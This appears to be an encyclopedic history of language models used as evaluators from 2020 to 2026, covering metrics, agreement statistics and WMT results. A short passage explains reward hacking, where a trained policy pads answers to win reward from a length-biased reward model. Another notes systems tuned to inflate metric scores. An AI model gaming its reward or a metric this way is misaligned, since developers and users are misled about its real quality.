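# The rise of language models as evaluators, 2020 to 2026

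## What an evaluator does and how its verdicts are checked

An evaluator reads a piece of text and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a label, or a preference for one text over another. In artificial intelligence research, most of the texts come from machines. People use the verdicts to decide, for example, which of two translation systems is better or whether a new version of a chatbot is fit for release, and to train new systems. Before 2020 the verdicts came mostly from human readers, who are slow and expensive, or from fixed formulas that count shared words. By 2026 language models produced a large share of them. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and a large language model (LLM) used this way is called a judge. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the practice.

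A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one word or piece of a word at a time. The passage it continues is called the prompt. A judge's prompt contains the instructions, the text to assess and usually the request that the text answers, and what the model writes next is the verdict. This method is appealing mainly because users can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. The reliance on wording is also a weakness. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which rewording the prompt changed the score for the same aspect of the same text.

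### Text without an answer key

A sentence can be translated correctly in many ways, so a program can't check a translation against a single right answer as it can with a sum. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count the correct English translations of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, about 24 words long on average. Annotators typed in interchangeable wordings for each phrase ("the Italian prime minister", "the prime minister of Italy"), and a tool chained the phrases into whole sentences. With all the annotators' work combined, the median Arabic sentence had about 21 billion translations and the median Chinese sentence about 26 billion. Some of these were clumsy English, and the sets were still incomplete. An independently written human translation differed from its nearest match by edits amounting to 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

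A translation has to keep the meaning of its source, but a request for advice constrains the answer much less, and readers also differ about what counts as good. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six volunteers had rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it captured the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and on nearly half of them the highest and lowest scores differed by two or more points. He, Shan and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct rating for criteria like this.

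### One text or two, with a reference or without

An evaluator can score one output alone (pointwise judging) or read two together and choose the better (pairwise judging). Li and colleagues add a listwise form for three or more. Pointwise judging needs fewer verdicts, since scoring a hundred texts takes 100 and comparing every text with every other takes 4,950. In pairwise judging, the evaluator does not have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but the verdict only ranks the two answers, and both may be bad.

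Evaluators also differ in whether they are given a reference, which is a text or answer, usually written by a person, that the evaluation treats as correct. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the machine translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which gets a score of 25%. A reference-based evaluator would compare that output with a human translation, "We don't speak Italian", while a reference-free evaluator would compare it only with the Italian sentence.

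Most of the older automatic evaluators are reference-based metrics. A metric is a fixed formula or trained model that scores a text, usually by comparing it with a reference. The comparison relies on the assumption, as Oliva and colleagues put it, that higher similarity means better quality. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, shows where this assumption fails. One Chinese-to-English system produced a two-word sentence, "Lanzmann wrote", with the name left in Chinese characters. Human raters rated it far below average, but it scored 0.71 out of 1 on BLEU, a formula that counts word sequences shared with the reference. A sound translation about the closure of two factories scored 0.07 because it used different words from the reference. Wei notes that good paraphrases with scores this low were rare in the data.

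### Comparing an evaluator with people

Researchers check an evaluator by running it on texts that people have already rated and measuring how closely its scores correlate with theirs. At WMT, the annual machine translation conference, raters in the years Wei describes scored each translation by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The organisers converted each score to its deviation from that rater's average, so that harsh and lenient raters could be compared, and then averaged over many raters.

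Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. The usual version is Pearson's *r*. For paired scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation is 1 when two raters' scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. It is the share of item pairs that the two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order.

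What the items are makes a great difference. Suppose *m* systems each write an output for *n* tasks, and let $X$ and $Y$ hold the human and automatic scores. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the two standard calculations, with $C$ for whichever correlation one prefers:

$$r_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} C(X_i, Y_i) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

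The text-level figure correlates the scores of the *m* outputs within each task and then averages over tasks. Wei and the WMT organisers call this level "segment". Some studies instead pool the texts from all tasks. The system-level figure averages each system's scores over all tasks before correlating them, so it reflects only whether the evaluator ranks whole systems correctly.

A metric's correlation with human judgments can be much higher across systems than across individual segments. Wei reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation was above 0.9 by system and below 0.5 by segment. For metrics of writing style, *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) gives correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 across eight systems and 0.33 to 0.42 across 640 sentences, although the sentence figures are Kendall's tau, which is normally lower than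 Pearson's *r* on the same data.

The main reason is averaging. Suppose the true quality of systems has a standard deviation of 5 points, each system is equally good on every task, and an evaluator's error on any one text has a standard deviation of 30 points. On single texts, the errors are much larger than the differences between systems, and the correlation with true quality is about 0.16. Averaging over 900 texts shrinks the error by a factor of 30 (the square root of 900) to 1 point and raises the correlation to 0.98. Another explanation, from Wei, is that a metric may detect only very bad outputs. Such a metric is of little use for telling a decent sentence from a good one, but it can be enough to rank systems if the weaker ones fail more often.

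Averaging verdicts over many texts cancels out an evaluator's errors only if those errors are independent of which system wrote the text. An evaluator that gives extra credit for length will overrate a system that writes long answers, no matter how many texts are averaged.

A system-level correlation can also be high because the systems are easy to tell apart. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated the correlation for ROUGE, the summarisation counterpart of BLEU, using only pairs of systems whose scores were as close as they typically are in published comparisons. It fell to nearly 0. The best kind of evaluator can also differ between the system and segment levels. In the 2025 WMT results of Lavie and colleagues, large language models were best at ranking systems, but older reference-based metrics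 beat them on single segments. The segment-level result surprised the organisers, who could not fully explain it.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

When verdicts are choices and not scores, the obvious measure is agreement: the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Most published figures for judges are of this kind, including the claim of over 80% agreement with people that helped to popularise them in 2023. The trouble is that two raters who pay no attention will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

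$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters compare answers A and B on 100 items and agree on 80. If each chooses A half the time, the probability that they agree by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 for both choosing A plus 0.5 × 0.5 for both choosing B, so $p_e$ = 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each chooses A 90% of the time and they still agree on 80 items, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Kappa is negative because these totals require both raters to choose A on 80 items and split on the other 20, so they never choose B together.

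Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert votes. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only part of the gap, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie. Norman and colleagues attribute the size of the gap to MT-Bench's balanced mix of labels, but chance agreement is higher when labels are lopsided, so a balanced mix should make the gap smaller.

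Neither number means much without a measure of how well people agree with each other. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the judge matched the human choice in 72.4% of decisive comparisons, while two human annotators agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs they shared. Such comparisons can overstate how well the judge does, because researchers often score it against the median of several human ratings, which is a steadier target than the single ratings used to compare people with each other. He and colleagues instead scored each person against the median of the other people's ratings. By that measure, the best published judges for three software tasks did worse than people overall.

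### From pairwise verdicts to scores

A pile of pairwise verdicts is not yet a ranking. The standard way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score *s* and sets the probability that A beats B to the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The verdicts are known and the scores are not, so a program searches for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the model requires preferences to be transitive. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences.

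The formula also shows that some errors distort the fitted scores more than others. With a lead of 3, the expected verdict is about 20 times as probable as its opposite, so a wrong verdict changes the scores a lot. With a lead of 0.1, the two verdicts are almost equally likely, and a wrong one changes the scores very little. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all picked the human's winner exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Rankings got markedly worse as the errors moved from close pairs to distant ones. Real judges do seem to err mostly on close pairs. In *ReFigBench*, agreement with people rose from 46.7% where the judge's two scores were within 2 points of each other to 87.0% where they were at least 10 apart. Brocai and Becker concede that this pattern is less reassuring when all the systems on a leaderboard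 are close.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how far this holds for current models. Five judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and Han and Kim fitted Bradley–Terry rankings of nine systems to the verdicts and to the votes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the voters, but its ranking had a tau of 0.89 with theirs, putting 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 21 of 36 pairs. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, and averaging does not remove a bias tied to particular systems. The low kappas are harder to interpret, because each comparison had only one user's vote. A judge with a poor record on single verdicts can therefore still produce a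 good ranking, but someone has to check the ranking too.

### Verdicts as rewards

Much of the training of chatbots uses the same formula. In reinforcement learning, the program being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Nobody can write down a formula for the reward of an open-ended answer, so developers learn one from preferences. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model's scores as *s*. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy. Although the reward model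 is trained on pairs, it scores each answer separately.

An evaluator's mistakes matter more in training than in a ranking. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers would misplace a system or two on a leaderboard, but in training it would reward the policy for padding thousands of times. This is called reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

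The table lists the tasks in roughly the order in which people handed them to language models. The dates mark when each practice became established in research or industry, though people continued to do part of the work in most of these tasks.

| Date | Task handed to a model | Who or what did it before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Scoring translations and summaries with trained metrics | Word-overlap formulas |
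| 2022–2023 | Scoring text from a written prompt | Trained metrics and human raters |
| From 2022 | Supplying preferences as rewards for open-ended answers | Human raters |
| From 2023 | Labelling data | Crowd workers |
| From 2023 | Choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and ranking chatbots | Users and expert raters |
| From 2023 | Checking AI products before and after release | Testers and staff reviewers |
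| From 2024 | Judging debates between models in oversight research | Human judges |
| From 2025 | Deciding whether an answer is correct when training models to reason | Exact matching and unit tests |
| 2025–2026 | Grading against written criteria during training | Experts and single-score reward models |

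## Scoring text with trained metrics, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 most researchers still scored machine-written text by counting shared words. BLEU, the usual formula for translation, takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the output and computes the share that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$:

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $b$ lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise. ROUGE, the usual formula for summaries, instead measures the share of the reference's words, or word pairs, that appear in the output.

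Suppose the reference is "The bridge reopened to traffic on Monday morning". The table scores a false translation and a fair paraphrase against it.

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed to traffic on Monday morning | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Drivers could use the bridge again from Monday morning | 4/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 | 0.50 |

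The false sentence scores well because only one of its words differs from the reference. The paraphrase scores zero on BLEU because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Sentence-level versions of BLEU use smoothing to avoid zeros, but the false sentence still scores far higher.

### Matching vectors instead of words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the matching but replaced the words with vectors. A vector here is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its sentence, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018, or one of its relatives. BERTScore runs the reference and the output through the model separately and compares every reference word with every output word. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each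 word then keeps only its best match in the other sentence. With reference vectors $x_i$ and output vectors $\hat{x}_j$, all scaled to length 1,

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j x_i^\top \hat{x}_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j \max_i x_i^\top \hat{x}_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ falls when the output leaves something out, $P$ falls when it adds something, and most people report $F$. In the bridge example, "drivers" can now get partial credit as a match for "traffic".

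Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the WMT translation data of 2018. For single sentences, its Kendall's tau with human ratings averaged 0.37 over seven languages translated into English, against 0.23 for BLEU. For whole systems, BERTScore had little room to improve on BLEU, whose correlation was already 0.97 or higher for six of the seven languages. For the seventh, Turkish, which had only five systems to compare, BERTScore's correlation was 0.50 and BLEU's was 0.66.

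Word order remained a weak point. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word but mean different things. Zhang and colleagues tested the metrics on a mix of such scrambled pairs and real paraphrases, and measured how often each metric scored a real paraphrase above a scrambled pair. BLEU did so 53% of the time and BERTScore 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

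### Learning from human ratings

BERTScore uses no human ratings, so it can only measure how similar an output is to the reference. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained BERT to predict the human rating itself. The model takes the reference and the output together as input, and a final layer produces a single score. Training minimizes the squared difference between that score and the human rating.

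Human ratings are scarce. For their test on the 2017 WMT data, Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 rated sentences to train on, so they added an earlier stage of training on synthetic pairs. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and altered them by blanking out words for BERT to fill in, by translating them into another language and back, and by dropping words at random. This gave about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version. Existing programs labeled the pairs with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values, the probability that a translation model would turn one sentence into the other, and a classifier's prediction of whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. BLEURT learned to predict these labels first, and then human ratings.

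On the 2017 data, BLEURT's average tau was 0.625, compared with 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU and 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore. Without the synthetic training stage, BLEURT's average was 0.598. Its lead over BERTScore was smaller on the 2019 data, at 0.338 to 0.320. Training on the synthetic labels taken from BLEU and ROUGE made the metric slightly worse.

BLEURT worked only for translations into English, and it ignored the sentence being translated. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, changed both. COMET uses a multilingual model to encode the source, the translation and the reference separately, and averages the word vectors of each text into a single sentence vector. Calling these $s$, $h$ and $r$, it passes the following combination to a small network that predicts the rating:

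$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors element by element. The products and differences give the network direct information about where the translation differs from the source and from the reference. Rei and colleagues also trained a version on rankings, so that it places the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

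The ranking version did best, with an average tau of 0.59 on the 2019 WMT data for translation from English into eight languages, compared with 0.49 for BERTScore and 0.36 for BLEU. Including the source text helped most for translation into English, which was never the output language in the model's training data. It raised tau by 0.107 to 0.155 there, compared with 0.024 to 0.051 for translation directions like those in the training data.

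### Scoring by likelihood

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, found a way to do without ratings again. A language model that writes text assigns a probability to each possible next word, so it can also report how probable it finds a text that something else wrote. BARTScore uses BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, and scores an output by how readily BART would have produced it. In the form that *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives, the score is the average log probability of the output's $N$ words, given a text $r$ to start from:

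$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, r)$$

If BART gives each word of an eight-word sentence a probability of 0.5, the score is −0.69. If one word instead has a probability of 0.001 because it is badly out of place, as "closed" ought to be in the bridge example, the score drops to −1.47.

What BARTScore measures depends on which text it starts from. Starting from the source document and scoring the summary tests whether the summary is faithful, while starting from the summary and scoring the reference tests whether the summary covers the same content as the reference. Yuan and colleagues report that some version of BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 tests. Given 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence, a BART model trained to summarise news picked the correct one 83.6% of the time, compared with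 83.9% for humans and 71.3% for BERTScore. On another set of much more condensed summaries, its correlation with human judgments of accuracy was only 0.18.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the main metrics on the 2019 WMT data for translation from seven languages into English. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human judges.

| Metric | Uses human ratings? | Average tau | Pairs in the human order |
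|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | 0.206 | 60% |
| BARTScore, plain | No | 0.281 | 64% |
| BERTScore | No | 0.317 | 66% |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.325 | 66% |
| BARTScore, with extra training and a prompt | Only to choose the prompt | 0.337 | 67% |
| COMET | Yes | 0.339 | 67% |

The comparison includes only pairs whose human scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100. Even so, the best metric got a third of them wrong, although some of that is due to noise in the ratings. Most of the improvement came from comparing vectors instead of counting words, and training on ratings added little for translation into English.

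Yuan and colleagues added the phrase "such as" to the text as the prompt in the table. The phrase makes no obvious sense there, but it raised the correlation for German from 0.205 to 0.238. They suggested that searching for good prompts might be a better use of effort than training on more ratings.

### GPT-judge

All of these metrics rate translations or summaries, mostly by comparing them with another text. GPT-judge, introduced in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), was among the first widely used graders built from a large language model, and it was trained to decide whether an answer is true. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Paying people to grade every new model's answers was expensive, so Lin and colleagues further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable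 values) on questions, answers and true-or-false labels. They wrote about 6,900 of the true and false answers themselves. Another 15,500 came from models, and they graded these by hand.

GPT-judge matched the human grade on 90 to 96% of answers from models left out of its training. When trained only on answers from the GPT families, it matched the human grade on 90% of answers from UnifiedQA, a model with a different design and answer style.

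Lin and colleagues also report 89.5% on answers written by a person. This result is weaker despite the similar figure, because 94% of those answers were truthful and a judge that marked every answer truthful would have scored 94%.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote its answers from the pages it found. On TruthfulQA, the paper used the automatic grader for plain GPT-3, where it closely tracked human grades. It used people to grade WebGPT because that model's answers were out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the grader had learned from. A trained grader can come to rely on the habits of particular models, such as phrasings that usually accompany a false answer, and those habits may not carry over to a model that works from web pages. Checking whether they did would have required human grades of WebGPT's answers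 anyway. The human graders judged 75% of WebGPT's answers true.

### New qualities, better systems and missing reasons

A trained metric predicts the kind of rating it was trained on. Lin and colleagues had to train a second model to score how informative an answer was. Rei and colleagues trained separate versions of COMET to predict overall ratings, the amount of editing a translation needed, and counts of errors by severity. When Sellam and colleagues applied BLEURT to descriptions generated from data, they treated meaning, grammar and fluency as separate prediction tasks. A version trained without the synthetic stage or the translation ratings needed about a third of the 4,677 rated examples to beat the older metrics on most of the tasks. A version trained with both roughly matched BERTScore before it was trained on any of the new ratings. Earlier training therefore reduced the number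 of new ratings needed, but anyone who wanted to score another quality, such as politeness, still had to collect some.

Metrics can also go out of date as the systems they score improve. Sellam and colleagues simulated this by training BLEURT on poor translations and testing it on good ones. Without pretraining on synthetic data, even a moderate gap in quality made BLEURT perform worse than BLEU. With pretraining, its performance held up until the most extreme setting, which left only 11.9% of the training data.

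The metrics also give no reasons. A COMET score of 0.6 does not show whether the translation is missing a clause or has a clumsy word, so a user who doubts the score has nothing to check. Translation researchers now test error detection separately. The first task in WMT (2026) is to mark the exact words that are wrong and say how serious each error is, and predicting a score comes second.

### Trained metrics and prompted models at WMT

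Most of the language models that Lavie and colleagues tested in the 2025 WMT campaign had no special training for the task and were given a written prompt. The table shows selected results for the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level figure is the share of system pairs that an evaluator ranks in the same order as people do, with partial credit that depends on how clear the difference is. The segment-level figure is a similar measure of accuracy for translations of the same passage.

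| Evaluator | Kind | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2, successor to an early prompted metric | Prompted model | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Vector matching | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BERTScore | Vector matching | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
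| COMET, 2022 version | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Trained metrics ranked systems less accurately than the best prompted models and, unexpectedly, less accurately than BLEU. The age of the underlying model does not explain this, since MetricX-25, Google Translate's entry, is built on Gemma 3, a recent language model. It was trained on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023 (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025).

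Part of the explanation is that developers now use trained metrics to build translation systems. A system can generate many candidate translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest, which raises the system's score more than its quality. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their metric-based ranking might favour such systems and that human evaluation would replace it. When Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis on a selection of systems, to allow for those tuned to metrics, COMET's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, about level with BLEU's, which barely changed. The test passages were also paragraph-length and harder than in earlier years, whereas COMET had been trained mostly on older ratings of single sentences.

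Trained metrics did better on single passages, where both of those in the table beat GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. On the two language pairs without references, MetricX-25 scored 0.514 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.496. Scoring by likelihood did poorly. The UvA-MT entry rated each translation by the average probability a Gemma model gave it, without using a reference, and its system-level score of 0.466 was no better than guessing.

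For the 2026 campaign, held in Budapest in October, the plan was to produce reference translations by correcting machine translations or by generating candidates and selecting among them. In earlier years, professional translators wrote the references from scratch. The change could affect BLEU, BERTScore and COMET scores, because a reference that began as one system's output may favour systems that translate in a similar way.

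## Scoring text by prompting a language model, 2022 to 2023

A developer who wanted to train a metric to score politeness first had to pay people to rate texts for politeness. In 2022 OpenAI began selling versions of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow written instructions. A model that could summarise an article when instructed might also be able to rate how polite a reply is. The developer would then only need to describe politeness in words, without collecting ratings. In February and March 2023, researchers published several procedures that work this way.

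### The likelihood of a text under an instruction

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, scored text by its likelihood, as in BARTScore, but added an instruction. To rate a summary's fluency, they gave a model the article and asked for a fluent and grammatical summary. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to the summary being rated, using the log probabilities of its words. The score comes from this probability rather than from a rating the model writes. The method assumes that a model told to write fluently will assign a higher probability to fluent text.

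GPTScore covers 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, and 22 qualities of text. Like most studies of this period, it reports Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, adding an instruction that mentions the quality raised the average correlation for coherence from 0.380 to 0.402. For consistency, fluency and relevance, the gain was between 0.009 and 0.014. The effect is probably small because a word's probability depends much more on the article and the preceding words than on which quality the prompt mentions.

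The choice of model mattered more. On whole conversations, GPTScore's average correlation with human ratings was 0.54 with one GPT-3 model, but only 0.14 with a later model of the same size that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. BARTScore's average was 0.06. The later GPT-3 model did better on summaries. Fu and colleagues did not determine why the results differed.

### A request for a score from 0 to 100

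*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) presents GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". The prompt includes the source sentence, the translation and optionally a human reference. The number the model writes is the translation's score, and a system's score is the average over its translations.

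Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to score translations, on the WMT data of 2022. The data covers 54 sets of translations in three language pairs, with individual errors marked by professionals. With GPT-4 and a reference translation, GEMBA ranked 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as the professionals did. Without a reference, the figure was 87.6%, higher than for any trained metric that used one. The best of those metrics, MetricX XXL, scored 85.0%, and BLEU scored 70.8%.

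Smaller models could not do the task. GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 model gave no usable answers. The next two, Babbage and Curie, produced numbers, but with the same prompt they ordered 39.1% and 54.4% of system pairs correctly, about as well as guessing. The first GPT-3.5 model ordered 85.8% correctly.

Even a capable model's accuracy could depend heavily on how the prompt asked for a rating. Without a reference, GPT-3.5-turbo ordered 86.9% of system pairs correctly when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, and 62.0% when it asked for one of five quality labels. With the labels, GPT-4 ordered 91.2% correctly.

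Using GPT-4 and a reference translation, GEMBA averaged a Kendall's tau of 0.37 on single sentences, slightly behind MetricX XXL at 0.40. Kocmi and Federmann suspected that tied scores were the cause. Without a reference, 60.6% of GPT-4's scores were exactly 95, and most of the rest were 90 or 100. At those frequencies, two translations picked at random get the same score about 41% of the time. Averages over thousands of sentences still differ between systems, because a better system gets 95 more often and 80 less often.

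### ChatGPT as a rater of summaries

Two groups soon tested ChatGPT as a rater of summaries. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) used prompts modelled on GEMBA's in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (NLG stands for natural language generation). They ran the prompts on the public website because OpenAI had not yet opened a programming interface for ChatGPT. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used the programming interface in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* and asked for four ratings from 1 to 5 in one reply.

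Both studies used SummEval, which contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Experts rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. At the text level, ChatGPT's correlation with the experts' ratings averaged 0.425 in the first study and 0.462 in the second, compared with 0.385 for a version of BARTScore trained on news summaries and 0.192 for ROUGE. On NewsRoom, another set of rated news summaries, ChatGPT's correlation was about 0.50 in both studies, well above ROUGE's but below plain BARTScore's 0.65.

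Wang and colleagues found one dataset where the usual order was reversed. Each ChatGPT figure in the table comes from one of the four prompts they tried.

| Dataset | How people rated the texts | ROUGE (single words) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Scored each summary directly | 0.192 | 0.425 |
| NewsRoom | Scored each summary directly | 0.119 | 0.504 |
| OpenMEVA (short stories) | Scored each story's overall quality | 0.014 | 0.507 |
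| RealSumm | Counted facts from the reference summary | 0.498 | 0.195 |

For RealSumm, annotators broke each reference summary into small units of content and scored a system's summary by how many of those units it contained. A summary got no credit for reporting an important fact that the reference had left out. The human scores therefore measured overlap with the reference, so ROUGE correlated well with them. Wang and colleagues call this a lexical bias in the dataset. A high correlation on such data is weak evidence that a metric measures summary quality.

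The mismatch is only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the same task as the RealSumm annotators, which was to decide whether each unit could be inferred from the summary. ChatGPT matched the human answer 64.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% for DAE, an older classifier.

Gao and colleagues also found that adding instructions to a prompt could make the scores worse. When they added definitions of the four qualities and step-by-step instructions from the human evaluation, the correlation for consistency fell from 0.435 to 0.338 at the text level and from 0.833 to −0.149 at the system level. The much larger drop at the system level is odd, since averaging normally improves the correlation. That drop was largest for the prompts that produced the most invalid replies. Gao and colleagues recorded these replies as missing, so the handling of missing scores may partly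 explain the result.

Prompting a language model was attractive because it cost less than hiring human annotators. Gao and colleagues spent about $3.20 to score all 1,600 SummEval summaries and estimated that one human annotator would cost $60. They assumed the annotator would need only five hours, or 11 seconds per summary, so the real difference was probably much larger.

### G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built a longer procedure around the request for a score:

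1. The user writes a description of the task and a definition of the quality. For coherence, the definition states that a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be a heap of related information.
2. The model writes a list of evaluation steps from that description, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
3. The user combines the description, definition and steps with the article and the summary. The prompt ends in a form with a blank for the rating, such as "Coherence:".
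4. The model fills in the blank, and the user calculates a weighted score from the probabilities of the possible ratings.

The second step, which Liu and colleagues call a chain of thought, consists of general instructions. In the coherence prompt, the model rates each summary without first writing out any reasoning about it.

The fourth step deals with the problem that GEMBA ran into. Models nearly always answer in whole numbers, and on a scale of 1 to 5 one number often dominates. Before a model writes a rating, however, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, including each of the five digits. G-Eval multiplies each rating $s_i$ by its probability and adds up the results:

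$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5 for one summary. Its weighted score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If the probabilities for a second summary are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its score is 3.7. The most probable rating is 4 for both summaries, so asking only for a rating would produce a tie. The weighted score ranks the first summary higher because the model gave it a higher probability of a 5 and a lower probability of a 3.

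GPT-4's API did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each prompt and used the share of each rating to estimate that rating's probability. With the first set of probabilities above, the standard error of an average of 20 ratings is 0.16, so this method would not reliably distinguish a score of 4.1 from one of 4.0.

The table gives average text-level correlations on SummEval from the G-Eval paper. UniEval is a trained evaluator from 2022.

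| Evaluator | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| ROUGE (single words) | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 |
| BARTScore, trained on news summaries | 0.385 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 |
| GPTScore with GPT-3.5 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.474 |
| GPT-4, bare request for a rating | 0.479 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the generated steps | 0.500 |
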